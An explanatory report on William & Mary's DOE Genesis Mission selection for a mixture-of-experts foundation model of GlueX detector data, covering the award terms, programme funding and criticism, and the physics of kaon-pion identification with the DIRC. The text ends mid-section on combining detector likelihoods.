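# William &amp; Mary's Genesis Mission award for AI in particle physics

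## What William &amp; Mary was awarded and what it plans to build

The Genesis Mission is a U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence. On 22 July 2026, DOE selected its first 278 projects, including one led by the data scientist Cristiano Fanelli at William & Mary, a university in Williamsburg, Virginia. The project concerns particle physics experiments, which collide particles with each other or with a target and use several detectors to record what flies out. Physicists now use separate software for nearly every step between the raw signals and a published measurement. Fanelli's team wants to build a single AI model that learns from the signals of several detectors at once and that other physicists can adapt to their own tasks.

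### The award

The project is titled "Mixture-of-Experts Foundation Models for Scalable Holistic Reconstruction, Modeling ...", and the Department of Energy's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026) names Fanelli as its principal investigator. It is a Phase I award, the smaller of the programme's two sizes, which runs for nine months and pays between $500,000 and $750,000, according to the DOE terms that Electric Energy Online (2026) reprinted in March. The exact amount is unpublished, as DOE's list includes no amounts and William & Mary (2026) gave none when it reported the selection on 27 July. Some other winners have published theirs, including the University of Maryland, whose *CS Faculty Join Federal Initiative to Speed AI-Powered Discovery* gives $720,000 for one of its Phase I projects, in quantum computing.

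Calling it an "award" is also slightly premature. In July, the Department of Energy (DOE) announced only a selection for award negotiations. DOE warns in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) that it may cancel those negotiations for any reason before it pays anything.

Three national laboratories are partners: Jefferson Lab in Virginia, Brookhaven in New York and SLAC in California. William & Mary's announcement and the project's entry in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) name only Fanelli, not the laboratories' scientists, and neither describes who will do what. The list includes this among 30 projects that Brookhaven supports but does not lead.

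During Phase I, the team plans to demonstrate its approach on data from GlueX, a Jefferson Lab experiment that fires high-energy photons into hydrogen. William & Mary suggests that, if this works, the team could adapt the framework to the Electron-Ion Collider, which is under construction at Brookhaven.

Fanelli has done research related to both machines for some time. William & Mary reported that in 2025 he won a National Science Foundation CAREER award, worth up to $500,000, to map the inside of protons and neutrons with deep learning. He also leads AID2E, which uses AI to optimise detector design for the Electron-Ion Collider. William & Mary's *W&M awarded $1M DOE grant to advance AI-assisted detector design* (2025) lists Brookhaven and Jefferson Lab as partners in AID2E, so two of the three laboratories in the new project already share a DOE grant with him.

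### From a collision to a measurement

In one type of collision at GlueX, a photon strikes a proton and produces a phi meson. The phi meson decays long before it can reach a detector, breaking into two kaons, one with positive charge and one with negative. Kaons and pions are both short-lived particles made of quarks, but pions are lighter and much more common. Much of the work described below is telling the two apart.

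When the kaons reach the detectors, they cross chambers full of gas and knock electrons loose, producing small pulses in nearby wires. Further out, other sensors register flashes of light or deposits of energy. For each hit, the electronics store roughly which channel fired, when, and how strongly. This detector-level data consists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, some of them noise, that have not yet been used to identify particles.

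In the next step, reconstruction, a tracking program sorts the wire hits into curves. A magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle, and bends it less if the particle is fast, so the curve's radius can be used to calculate the particle's momentum. The formula is p ≈ 0.3 × B × r, where p is the momentum at right angles to the field in GeV/c, B is the field in teslas, and r is the radius in metres. A second program groups neighbouring signals in the calorimeter, the detector that stops particles, and adds up their energy.

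The tracking program can now supply each kaon's momentum, but physicists also need its speed to identify it as a kaon, because a heavier particle with the same momentum moves more slowly. At 1 GeV/c, a pion travels at 99% of the speed of light and a kaon at 90%, so they are easy to tell apart. At 3 GeV/c, the speeds are 99.9% and 98.7%. Because identification gets harder as momentum rises, experiments add special detectors for it. Some detectors time the particle's flight, and others measure the angle of its Cherenkov light, the faint glow a charged particle gives off when it travels through a material faster than light does. Each detector typically has its own program to calculate how well the signal fits a pion and how well it fits a kaon, and another program combines the results.

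Only then does the physics analysis begin. The physicist wants to know whether the two kaons came from a phi, and adds up their energies and momenta to find out. In units where the speed of light is 1, the mass of the parent is

M² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

For a phi this comes to about 1.02 GeV. But each energy E depends on the mass that the identification step assigned. If the phi decayed at right angles to its direction of flight and the software misidentified both kaons as pions, the same two tracks would give a parent mass of 0.38 GeV, and the event would be lost from the phi sample.

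Physicists also use simulation to work out how many phis the detectors missed. They generate artificial collisions, follow each particle through the detector material with a program called Geant4, and put the resulting artificial hits through the same chain as real ones. Geant4 is accurate but slow. *Generalizable Foundation Models for Calorimetry via Mixtures-of-Experts and Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning* (2026), a paper from Fanelli's group, cites estimates that the demand for simulation will soon exceed the available computing. This is why physicists are interested in fast simulation, where a trained model produces plausible hits directly.

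The chain's weakness is that each program passes on only a summary. The tracking program passes on a momentum and a direction, and later steps usually don't use the hits behind them. If the kaon scattered slightly on its way out, the direction is slightly wrong. The Cherenkov program measures its angle from that direction, so the error carries over and is hard to detect. Fanelli wants a model that works from the hits of all the detectors together, "capturing correlations before the information is distilled into high-level reconstructed observables", as he told William & Mary. An advantage of separate programs is that physicists can test each one by itself, replace it without changing the rest, and estimate how much error it adds. They would need another way to establish that kind of trust in a single large model.

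### The machine-learning terms

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means changing the weights a little at a time until the formula's outputs come close to the desired ones.

The transformer is the kind of network used in today's large language models. Its input is a list of items, such as the words of a sentence. For each item, it computes a score against every other item, turns the scores into fractions that add up to 1, and mixes in information from the other items in those proportions. In "the kaon hit the wall because it was fast", a trained transformer can give "kaon" a large share when it processes "it". If the items are detector hits instead of words, the same operation can link a signal in an outer chamber to the inner signals on the same curve. Because every hit is scored against every other, doubling the number of hits from 1,000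 to 2,000 raises the number of scores from one million to four million.

A foundation model is trained once on a large general dataset and then adapted to many tasks. The first stage, called pretraining, usually needs no labels. A language model is trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. A physics model might be trained to predict hidden hits, which it can only do well if its weights come to reflect facts such as the smooth curve of tracks. Training without labels is useful here because nobody can tell for certain from a recorded collision which hits a kaon left, so labels of that sort come mostly from simulation.

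Many existing foundation models for particle physics start later in the data-processing chain. One example is OmniLearned, which Berkeley Lab describes as state of the art in particle physics and promising in other sciences. It works on jets, which are narrow sprays of particles from a collision, and its input is a list of particles that reconstruction has already found. Fanelli's team proposes to start earlier, from the detector hits.

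A pretrained model can be adapted to a particular task in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on that task. For example, a team might train the model on 100,000 simulated tracks labeled "pion" or "kaon", letting all the weights change. This produces a separate model that is good at that task. The alternative is to freeze the pretrained model, called the backbone, and train only a small extra network, called an adapter, on top of it, so ten tasks would need ten small adapters and one large backbone.

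The frozen version is also a better test of how much the backbone has learned. A small adapter can learn little of the physics on its own, so if it does well, most of the useful information must already be in the backbone's output. *FM4NPP* (2025), the paper on a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics from Brookhaven and its partners, reports that with frozen weights and an adapter for each task, the model beat the baseline models on every task tried.

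A Mixture of Experts makes a network larger without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run it. It replaces one layer with several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that selects which experts process each input. If the router selects two of eight experts, three quarters of the layer is unused for any given hit. *FM4NPP* lists this design and the transformer among the three most prominent for building large models. The two are easy to combine because the experts can be placed inside a transformer.

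In many mixture-of-experts models, nobody assigns the experts a subject. The router learns during training which data to send to each expert, and the resulting division may not match any category a physicist would recognise. Designers can also set the division themselves, for example with one expert for each detector or each kind of particle. William & Mary describes components that learn "different aspects of detector data" while working together, which fits either approach.

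The evidence for all these models includes a measure called the AUC, or area under the curve. A classifier that separates kaons from pions gives each track a score, which is higher the more the track looks like a kaon. The physicist picks a threshold and accepts every track that scores above it. A lower threshold keeps more kaons but also lets in more pions. The curve plots the share of kaons kept against the share of pions let in, over all thresholds. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen kaon scores higher than a randomly chosen pion.

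If three kaons score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two pions score 0.6 and 0.2, the kaon scores higher in five of the six kaon-pion pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Near the top of the scale, the distance from 1 is more useful, because going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the number of pairs in the wrong order.

A classifier with a high AUC can still produce an impure sample, because AUC doesn't depend on how common each particle is. If there are ten pions for every kaon, and a threshold keeps 90% of the kaons but only 5% of the pions, more than a third of the accepted tracks are pions.

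### Reusing a design and reusing weights

Two quite different achievements go by the name of "transfer", and the claims for this project are hard to judge without separating them.

A team can reuse a model's design by taking the network's layout, and perhaps its code, and training it from scratch for a new detector. This saves the effort of inventing a new network and shows that the layout is flexible. But the new model starts with random weights, so it keeps nothing the first model learned and needs as much data and computing as any other new model.

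A team can instead reuse the trained weights, either frozen or as the starting point for fine-tuning. The claim is then that what the model learned from one detector helps with another. To test this, the team can train two copies of the same design on the same new data, one starting from the old weights and one from random weights. If the first reaches a given AUC with 1,000 labelled tracks and the second needs 50,000, the old weights helped. If the two perform equally well at every sample size, only the design has transferred, even if both scores are high.

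Fanelli uses both senses. In one statement to William & Mary, he describes an "adaptable architecture" that physicists can fine-tune for different tasks and eventually transfer across experiments, though an architecture is a design and, strictly speaking, one can only fine-tune weights. Elsewhere in the same announcement, he speaks of adapting "the same pretrained model" and even transferring it to other experiments, which is plainly a claim about weights and a much stronger one. His comparison with language models also supports the stronger reading, since people who adapt a language model very rarely start again from random weights.

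### Three promises

The plan contains three promises, and the team could keep any one of them without the others.

The first is one model for many tasks. William & Mary lists detector simulation, particle identification, event reconstruction and physics analysis, and Fanelli adds noise filtering. There is a decent theoretical reason to think that some of these belong together. Simulation asks which hits a kaon would probably leave. Identification asks how probable a kaon is, given the hits. Bayes' rule connects the two:

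P(kaon | hits) ∝ P(hits | kaon) × P(kaon)

A model that has learned the first quantity on the right well for each kind of particle therefore has most of what it needs to calculate the left-hand side. But one model may not do both jobs as well as two specialized models. If an experiment already has a good identification program, it gains little from a general model that is slightly worse at identification, unless the general model saves a lot of development time. A fair test would compare the shared model with the best dedicated program for each task.

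The idea of one model for many detectors also has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the same design works on a Cherenkov detector and then, after separate training, on a calorimeter. Fanelli means the strong form, in which one model takes in hits from several detectors together for the same collision. Only this form could catch the scattered kaon described above. It is also awkward to build, because the model needs a common format for different kinds of signal. A wire hit is mostly a position and a time, a calorimeter hit is mostly an energy, and a Cherenkov detector records single particles of light on a grid of pixels. A Mixture of Experts may suit this, since different experts can handle different signals. Fanelli expects that reading the detectors jointly will "potentially" improve performance. That caution seems right, because the model can only recover information that the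 existing summaries lose, and they may lose very little.

The last and most ambitious promise is one model for many experiments. GlueX sends photons into a stationary target, whereas the Electron-Ion Collider will bring two beams together, with different detectors and different particles produced. To work on both, a pretrained model would have to learn something about how particles behave in matter that applies to both experiments. The collider is still under construction, so for now any test on it has to use simulated data.

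According to William & Mary, Phase I uses only GlueX data. The team can test the first two promises within the nine months, and the move to another experiment depends on the results.

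## The Genesis Mission: funding rules and the chance of a second phase

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, mainly by getting researchers to use AI. DOE leads the programme, which makes some sense because it owns 17 national laboratories, with their supercomputers and particle accelerators, and funds more basic physical science than any other federal agency. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the programme.

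DOE began with infrastructure, awarding more than $320 million in December 2025 to start the American Science and Security Platform, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The platform includes the American Science Cloud, a shared service for storing and analysing data, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which prepares datasets and trains AI models for science.

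A team like Fanelli's gets access to this platform, including supercomputers and commercial AI models, and DOE expects it to put its own data and models there in return. DOE told applicants to describe how much computing time they needed but added that it "does not intend to imply" it would meet those needs. For a project that has to pretrain a large model within months, computing time could easily be harder to get than money.

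Fanelli's award comes from a much smaller pool of money than the sums reported in news about the programme. More than 15 federal agencies have pledged over $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, but the pledges include datasets and the use of facilities as well as cash. Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar resources.

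### The call for proposals

That funding comes from *The Genesis Mission* (2026), a Department of Energy (DOE) call numbered DE-FOA-0003612 and issued on 17 March 2026. DOE expected to spend $293.76 million across 21 topics. Seventeen come from a list of 26 national challenges that DOE had published in February, and the other four are general needs such as cybersecurity. Each topic is divided into focus areas, and a Phase I team had to choose exactly one.

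Phase I awards pay $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, or about $667,000 to $1 million a year. Phase II awards run for three years at three to five times that yearly rate. They range from $2 million a year (three times the lowest Phase I rate) to $5 million a year (five times the highest), for a total of $6 million to $15 million. The Department of Energy sets out this calculation in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026).

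The rules on partners also change between the phases. A Phase I team needs members from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, industry, and universities or nonprofits. William & Mary and its three partner laboratories meet this requirement. A Phase II team must include at least one laboratory and at least one company, but including a university is only "strongly encouraged". William & Mary named no company among its partners, so Fanelli would probably have to recruit one. That shouldn't be very hard, because a partner can join without DOE funding if it contributes ideas. A company that does take DOE money must cover at least 20% of its own research costs.

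DOE let each institution lead only one application per focus area, and each scientist lead only one in total. In March it discouraged teams from submitting a single joint application with the partners as subrecipients. On 17 April, 11 days before the deadline, it reversed this and began to encourage such applications "very strongly". A few days later it extended the deadline to 1 May.

If the negotiations succeed, the Department of Energy either reimburses costs, as with an ordinary research grant, or pays when the team reaches agreed milestones, according to an earlier version of its FAQ. Milestone payments are riskier for a university, which has to pay salaries whether or not a model trains on schedule.

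### Focus area 14A

The call's fourteenth topic is "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos". DOE hopes for an AI that learns from particle collisions, nuclear decays and sky surveys together, then proposes extensions to the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces.

Focus area 14A, "Foundation Models of Particle Interactions and Cosmic Physics", is closer to what a small team could attempt. DOE asks for the data needed to train such models and for work covering the analysis chain "from detector-level through to final scientific artifacts".

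Neither William & Mary nor Brookhaven National Laboratory states the project's focus area, but it is very likely 14A. The project's title contains "foundation models" and "particle interactions". Fanelli wants to start from detector-level data and support everything up to physics analysis, and DOE names the Electron-Ion Collider in 14A. The alternatives fit less well. Area 14B is reserved for DUNE, a neutrino experiment. Area 14C covers methods for very large datasets, and also AI-assisted design, which Fanelli has worked on, but it doesn't ask for foundation models.

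The match is weakest on theory. DOE wants 14A projects to include the results of advanced theoretical calculations, but William & Mary's description is almost entirely about detectors. The word "interpretation" in the title may be meant to cover theory.

DOE's offices for high energy physics and nuclear physics jointly run focus area 14A. The high energy physics office put about $15 million into the whole call and the nuclear physics office up to $20 million, according to *Genesis Mission* (2026), a set of slides from Berkeley Lab. Their combined $35 million would pay for 46 to 70 Phase I awards, but it also had to cover several other focus areas. A single Phase II award at the top rate would use over 40% of it. DOE's computing office has offered to share costs in any focus area, so the real limit is somewhat higher.

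### What the team has to show

DOE wants Phase I teams to find out whether their approach has an "AI advantage". It doesn't define the term exactly, but its examples make it fairly clear that AI should make some real piece of research measurably better or faster. A team could show more accurate predictions, quicker experiments, or performance that keeps improving as it adds data or computing power. Each team proposed its own measures in about half a page of its application, and DOE prefers numerical ones. One target in MIT's *GENESIS Phase I Proposal*, also written for 14A, is to cut the labelled data needed for some tasks at least fourfold. William & Mary's announcement gives no targets.

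Improvement with scale can be a misleading measure of a foundation model, because a model can improve steadily and still be worse than existing software. Suppose a model puts 4% of kaon-pion pairs in the wrong order when trained on one million GlueX events, 2% with ten million, and 1% with 100 million. If GlueX's existing software gets only 0.5% wrong, the model would need a billion events to match it on the same trend. DOE says it wants to know whether a project is "on a trajectory" to something transformative, and a team could pass on that basis without yet having built anything a GlueX physicist would prefer to use.

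DOE judges the results at a go/no-go review, at least six months into the award. A team that needs more time can ask to postpone the review by up to three months. A "go" decision makes the team eligible for Phase II but does not guarantee more money. When DOE announced the call in *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026), it promised successful Phase I teams only the chance to compete for Phase II.

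Even if the project passes, it may not receive a Phase II award. DOE may leave focus area 14A out of its 2027 competition; it had not chosen the focus areas when it last updated the FAQ in April. Congress may not provide the money. The team may also lose the competition, since DOE expects to choose "only a small fraction" of Phase I teams. Projects without a Phase II award will end.

The published dates are also hard to reconcile. The call's cover gives 17 December 2026 as the deadline for Phase I teams to apply for Phase II, and the Department of Energy (DOE) kept that date when it updated the call's web page in April. But DOE told applicants to budget from 1 July 2026, and a team that started that day would not complete six months until 1 January 2027. Fanelli's team, which DOE selected on 22 July, would do so in late January at the earliest.

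DOE may intend to hold the review after teams apply, with their applications in hand. One line in the call describes the Phase II proposal as part of the go/no-go process, but according to the FAQ, the review determines who may apply. DOE plans to amend or replace the call in fiscal year 2027, which began in October, and that would be an obvious time to set a new date.

### The odds and the bill

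DOE received more than 5,000 proposals and selected 278, a success rate of under 6%. A scientist's chance of winning was probably even lower, because the limit of one application per focus area forced many universities to choose among their own scientists first. Reviewers judged a technical plan of at most five pages, so their approval is decent evidence that the idea is sensible and the team credible, but little evidence that the model will work.

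Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. At Phase I rates, 278 awards would cost between $139 million and $209 million. The actual total is higher because the Department of Energy's count includes a three-year, $60 million nuclear energy project.

In October, DOE added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six more Phase I awards (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The Phase II teams had applied directly rather than coming up through Phase I, which had barely begun. DOE allowed this for teams that believed they had already met the goals of Phase I. One of the 12, led by MIT, will use AI to speed up lattice quantum chromodynamics, the supercomputer calculation of how quarks and the force between them behave.

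DOE gives its first-year total as 297 projects. But 278, 12 and 6 make 296, and DOE doesn't explain the extra one.

The costs below assume that every July project except the nuclear one is a Phase I award. The last column also assumes that DOE pays for three-year projects in equal yearly installments.

| Awards | Number | Full cost | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, July | 277 | $139–208 million | $139–208 million |
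| Nuclear energy project | 1 | $60 million | $20 million |
| Phase II, October | 12 | $159 million | $53 million |
| Phase I, October | 6 | $3–4.5 million | $3–4.5 million |
| Total | 296 | $361–431 million | $215–285 million |

The full cost is well above the $293.76 million DOE expected to have, but the first-year cost is within that amount. So DOE may well be counting on future budgets for the rest. If so, the projects it has already chosen will need about $73 million in each of the next two years, before any Phase I team advances to Phase II.

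If DOE made another 12 Phase II awards in 2027 and gave each to a single Phase I team, about 4% of Phase I teams would advance. DOE also allows several Phase I teams to combine, and the MIT-led group intended from the outset to join two related projects. If every award went to a group of three teams, the share would rise to about 13%. DOE plans to open the 2027 competition to new applicants too, which would lower the share. For Fanelli, joining a larger bid is probably a better route to Phase II than competing alone, though he might have to give up some control over the design.

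### Criticism, and the 2027 budget

The most detailed criticism comes from IFP, a Washington think tank that broadly supports the programme. Shortly before the July selections, it argued that DOE had taken on too much. The Genesis Mission has 26 goals, whereas the Manhattan Project, to which the White House had compared it, had one. IFP also thought that building a general platform and solving particular challenges were different jobs, and that DOE should decide which came first. It noted that the 21 topics in the call only partly match the 26 challenges.

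The call's numbers support the complaint about breadth. It has 99 focus areas, according to the Berkeley Lab slides. An even split of the $293.76 million would give each area about $3 million, half of the smallest Phase II award. DOE has not narrowed the list in response. Energy Secretary Chris Wright saw the number of good proposals as a reason to invest more, and the programme gained additional goals in quantum technology over the year.

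IFP also wanted measurable outcomes. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Gil had given Congress some measures before the challenges came out: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the AI models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. The first two are inputs, which DOE can increase without producing any discoveries. Adoption is a better test and would suit Fanelli's project well. If GlueX physicists choose the new model when they could keep using their old software, that is good evidence that it has an advantage.

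IFP also warned that companies lead in building AI models for science, so DOE should ask what any new government-funded model would add. This project would add a model that companies are unlikely to build, because almost nobody would buy one trained on the hits of a single nuclear physics experiment at Jefferson Lab. IFP itself counts datasets from particle detectors among DOE's particular strengths.

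The short awards seem a more serious problem for Fanelli. Six months is not long to prepare data from several detectors, train a model and compare it fairly with existing software. DOE would presumably say that Phase I only has to show promise and that teams can postpone the review, but a review postponed by three months falls at the end of the award. Even a prompt review leaves only three months of funding, and in 2026 DOE made its Phase II announcement on 8 October, nearly five months after the 19 May deadline. If the next round is as slow, a winning team could go some time without Genesis money to pay the students and postdocs who built the model.

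IFP found that most of the programme's money comes from DOE's regular annual budget, much of it from funds that had supported existing work at the Office of Science, and it urged DOE to keep funding basic research outside the programme. In November, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because when the nuclear physics office puts $20 million into the call, the money still goes to nuclear physics, but a physicist whose work has no use for AI can no longer apply for it.

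New money would ease that conflict, but Congress has so far resisted the White House's request. The administration asked for $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2027 for a new DOE office of AI and quantum technology, which would support the Genesis Mission and build supercomputers. Both chambers rejected the request, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft in November would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices. That is more than the whole 2026 call, but it would also have to pay for other parts of the programme.

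"We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson, and said he had been making his case to both parties for months. He calls the mission a decade-long effort and says it cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. DOE is operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure that expires on 11 December, six days before the published deadline for Phase II applications.

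## The GlueX experiment and the case for reading its detectors together

To show DOE that AI offers an advantage, Fanelli's team has to improve on what GlueX physicists can already do with their data. That is fairly hard because the experiment's software already combines data from its detectors in several ways. The software's clearest remaining weakness is in telling fast kaons from fast pions.

### Mesons with an excited gluon field

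GlueX is short for "Gluonic Excitation". Gluons carry the strong force, which holds quarks together. An ordinary meson is a quark and an antiquark joined by a gluon field in its lowest energy state. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, also predicts hybrid mesons, in which the field itself is excited, rather like a plucked string. Physicists want to find and map these hybrids to learn what gluons contribute to the particles they hold together.

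Some hybrids have a combination of quantum numbers that no ordinary meson can have. The numbers are the spin J, the parity P (whether the wave function changes sign in a mirror) and the charge conjugation C (whether it changes sign when particles and antiparticles swap places). For a quark and an antiquark with orbital angular momentum L and combined spin S, which is 0 or 1,

P = (−1)^(L+1) and C = (−1)^(L+S)

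A meson with J = 1, P = −1 and C = +1 must be more than a quark and an antiquark. In a quark-antiquark pair, P = −1 means that L is even, and C = +1 then means that S is 0. J therefore equals L, which is even, so J cannot be 1.

The best candidate is a particle named π₁(1600), which two experiments, E852 at Brookhaven and VES in Russia, reported in decays to three pions in the 1990s. The E852 physicists then analyzed a larger dataset and found that their signal came from leaving terms out of the fit, as Belov and Afzal (2026) recount in *Search for π₁(1600) in a three-pion system at GlueX*. COMPASS, an experiment at CERN, has since reported the particle.

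All three experiments used pion beams, and there is less evidence from photon beams. CLAS, another Jefferson Lab experiment, found no sign of the particle in three-pion decays. *Upper Limit on the Photoproduction Cross Section of the Spin-Exotic π₁(1600)* (GlueX Collaboration, 2024) gives the first limits on how often photons can produce it. Belov and Afzal have started a three-pion search at GlueX. Their initial fit to 1.48 million events reproduces a well-known meson, the a₂(1320), but does not yet include the exotic component.

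Kaons matter because some hybrids should decay into them and others should contain a strange quark. Strange mesons have no definite C, so a strange hybrid can have the same quantum numbers as an ordinary excited kaon. According to Li (2026), in *Strangeness Production at GlueX*, physicists would have to recognise a strange hybrid from the whole pattern of masses and decays. That takes large samples of kaons with few pions mixed in.

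### The beam, the target and the detectors

Jefferson Lab's accelerator sends 12 GeV electrons through a diamond about 50 micrometres thick. Some electrons swerve as they pass the carbon atoms and give off a photon. The diamond's regular crystal structure makes photons near 9 GeV especially common and also polarises them, so their electric fields tend to line up in one direction. A magnet steers the electrons into a set of counters called the tagger, which measures how much energy each electron has left. The photon has the rest, so physicists know its energy to about 0.1%.

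The photons travel 75 metres to a hole 5 millimetres wide, which lets through the most strongly polarised part of the beam. Those that pass through enter a target of liquid hydrogen 30 centimetres long. Only about one in 6,500 of the photons near 9 GeV produces a collision of the kind GlueX studies. Detectors around and behind the target record the particles that come out. Several of them use scintillator, a material that flashes when a charged particle crosses it.

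| Detector | Construction | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Start counter | 30 scintillator paddles around the target | Which bunch of beam photons caused the event |
| Central drift chamber | 3,522 gas-filled straws, each with a wire | Wide-angle tracks, and energy lost in the gas |
| Forward drift chamber | 24 flat wire chambers | Tracks within about 20° of the beam |
| Barrel calorimeter | Lead sheets and scintillating fibres | Energy and arrival time, from 11° to 126° |
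| DIRC | 48 bars of fused silica | Angle of Cherenkov light, within 11° |
| Time-of-flight wall | Two crossed layers of scintillator | Arrival time, within 13° |
| Forward calorimeter | Lead tungstate crystals and lead glass | Energy, from 1° to 11° |

Much of this equipment is second-hand. The magnet around the drift chambers was built at SLAC in the early 1970s, the DIRC's bars come from BaBar, a former SLAC experiment, and some of the lead glass comes from E852.

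Before GlueX had the DIRC, it relied mainly on timing to separate pions from kaons, which worked up to about 2 GeV/c. At that momentum, a pion reaches the time-of-flight wall, 5.5 metres from the target, half a nanosecond before a kaon. At 4 GeV/c, the difference is only an eighth of a nanosecond.

GlueX records only some collisions. Its trigger, a fast electronic filter, adds up the energy in the calorimeters and keeps an event if the total is high enough. In 2017 and 2018, the main years of the first phase (GlueX-I), the experiment recorded about 40,000 events, or 600 megabytes, a second. *The GlueX Beamline and Detector* (Adhikari, Akondi and colleagues, 2020), whose many authors include Fanelli, reports a total of around 270 billion events and 3 petabytes.

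The second phase, GlueX-II, began in 2020 with about twice as many photons. *Physics with CEBAF at 12 GeV and Future Opportunities* (2021) gives its event rate as 80,000 a second. About a tenth of recent triggers came from an instrument that monitors the beam, according to *Performance of the Pair Spectrometer in Hall D at Jefferson Lab* (2026), but that still leaves plenty of unlabelled data for pretraining. Even 1% of GlueX-I is 2.7 billion events, so the team is much more likely to run out of computing time than data.

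Physicists have since replaced the inner part of the forward calorimeter with 1,596 lead tungstate crystals, mainly to study mesons that decay into several photons. They began taking data with the crystals in April 2025. The upgrade cost about $5 million, according to *Installation and first commissioning results of the JEF lead tungstate calorimeter* (2025). Somov, Berdnikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Commissioning of the large-scale lead tungstate scintillating calorimeter* that the crystals are half as wide as the lead-glass blocks and measure energy about twice as precisely.

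If Fanelli's team pretrains the model on hits from GlueX-I, the model will need at least some further training to use the new crystals, because that data contains no hits from them. But adapting the model to the crystals would also be a good early test of transfer, because the beam, the particles and most of the other detectors stay the same.

### How the DIRC works

Light travels more slowly in fused silica than in empty space, by a factor n of about 1.47. A fast enough particle overtakes its own light there and produces a cone of Cherenkov light around its path. In a time t, the particle moves a distance βct, where β is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light c, and the light moves ct/n. The angle θ between the two directions is therefore given by

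cos θ = (ct/n) / (βct) = 1/(nβ)

A pion moves faster than a kaon of the same momentum, so its cone is slightly wider. These are the angles at three momenta:

| Momentum | Pion angle | Kaon angle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GeV/c | 47.08° | 46.42° | 11.6 milliradians |
| 3.5 GeV/c | 47.09° | 46.61° | 8.5 milliradians |
| 6 GeV/c | 47.12° | 46.96° | 2.9 milliradians |

A milliradian is about 0.06°. To a good approximation, the difference is

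Δθ ≈ (m_K² − m_π²) / (2p²√(n² − 1))

where m_K and m_π are the masses of the kaon and pion and p is the momentum. Doubling the momentum therefore cuts the difference to a quarter.

Part of the light hits the surface of the bar at a shallow enough angle to reflect completely. It bounces along the bar, which is up to 4.9 metres long, and the reflections preserve the information about its original angle. At the end it passes into a tank of distilled water, where mirrors focus it onto light sensors with a total of 11,520 pixels. The sensors typically detect between 10 and 30 photons per track.

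The standard software then works backwards from each pixel, using a look-up table that lists every direction in which a photon could have left the bar and reached it. The software compares these directions with the direction of the track to get possible values of θ, some of which are wrong because the photon took a different path. Finally, it calculates how well the photons together fit a pion and how well they fit a kaon.

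Ali, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Initial performance of the GlueX DIRC detector*, tested this on pions and kaons from real collisions, which they had identified without using the DIRC. At 3.5 GeV/c, a single photon gave the angle to within 7.4 milliradians, nearly as much as the whole difference between the two particles. Averaging over N photons helps, but only up to a point:

σ_track² = σ_photon²/N + σ_shared²

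With 27 photons, the first term contributes 1.4 milliradians. The shared error, which comes from the track's direction and any misalignment of the detector, contributes 1.6 milliradians. It affects every photon from a track, so collecting more photons doesn't reduce it.

The total error was 2.2 milliradians, somewhat better than the 2.5 that physicists had forecast in the detector's proposal, *A study of decays to strange final states with GlueX* (2014). The full calculation separated pions from kaons by 3.0 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98 if the scores follow bell curves. At 6 GeV/c, the same angular error would separate them by only 1.3 standard deviations, for an AUC of about 0.82. In *Application of a Mixture of Experts-based Foundation Model to the GlueX DIRC* (2026), Fanelli, Giroux and colleagues try their own model on this detector alone and also identify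 momenta above about 3 GeV/c as the difficult region.

The shared error is the best argument for a joint model at GlueX. If the track points slightly the wrong way, photons on one side of the cone appear at too large an angle and those on the other side at too small an angle. A model that used the tracking hits and the photons together could, in principle, use this pattern to correct the track. Removing the shared error completely, which no model will manage, would raise the separation at 6 GeV/c from 1.3 to about 2.0 standard deviations. Better alignment could achieve some of that improvement without AI. Ali and colleagues found a shared error of only 1.2 milliradians in their simulation and concluded that they could still improve the calibration.

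### Multiplying the evidence

Physicists usually combine detectors by multiplying likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of a detector's reading if the particle is of a certain kind. With two detectors, A and B, the odds of a kaon are

P(K)/P(π) × L_A(K)/L_A(π) × L_B(K)/L_B(π)

where the first ratio is how common kaons are compared with pions. Belle II, a collider experiment in Japan, does this with six detectors. Adachi, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) describe in *Charged-hadron identification at Belle II* how each detector supplies its own likelihood for each kind of particle, given the momentum from the tracking. GlueX can also combine its measurements into one probability, but Adhikari and colleagues found that loose cuts on timing and energy loss were enough for the first analyses.

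Multiplication is correct only if the detectors' errors are independent. Physicists on MPD, an experiment in Russia, state this assumption in *Bayesian Approach to Particles Identification in the MPD Experiment* (2024): "the responses of different detectors do not depend on each other".

Suppose kaons and pions are equally common, and the time-of-flight wall and the DIRC each favour a kaon by 3 to 1. If their errors are independent, the combined odds are 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of a kaon.

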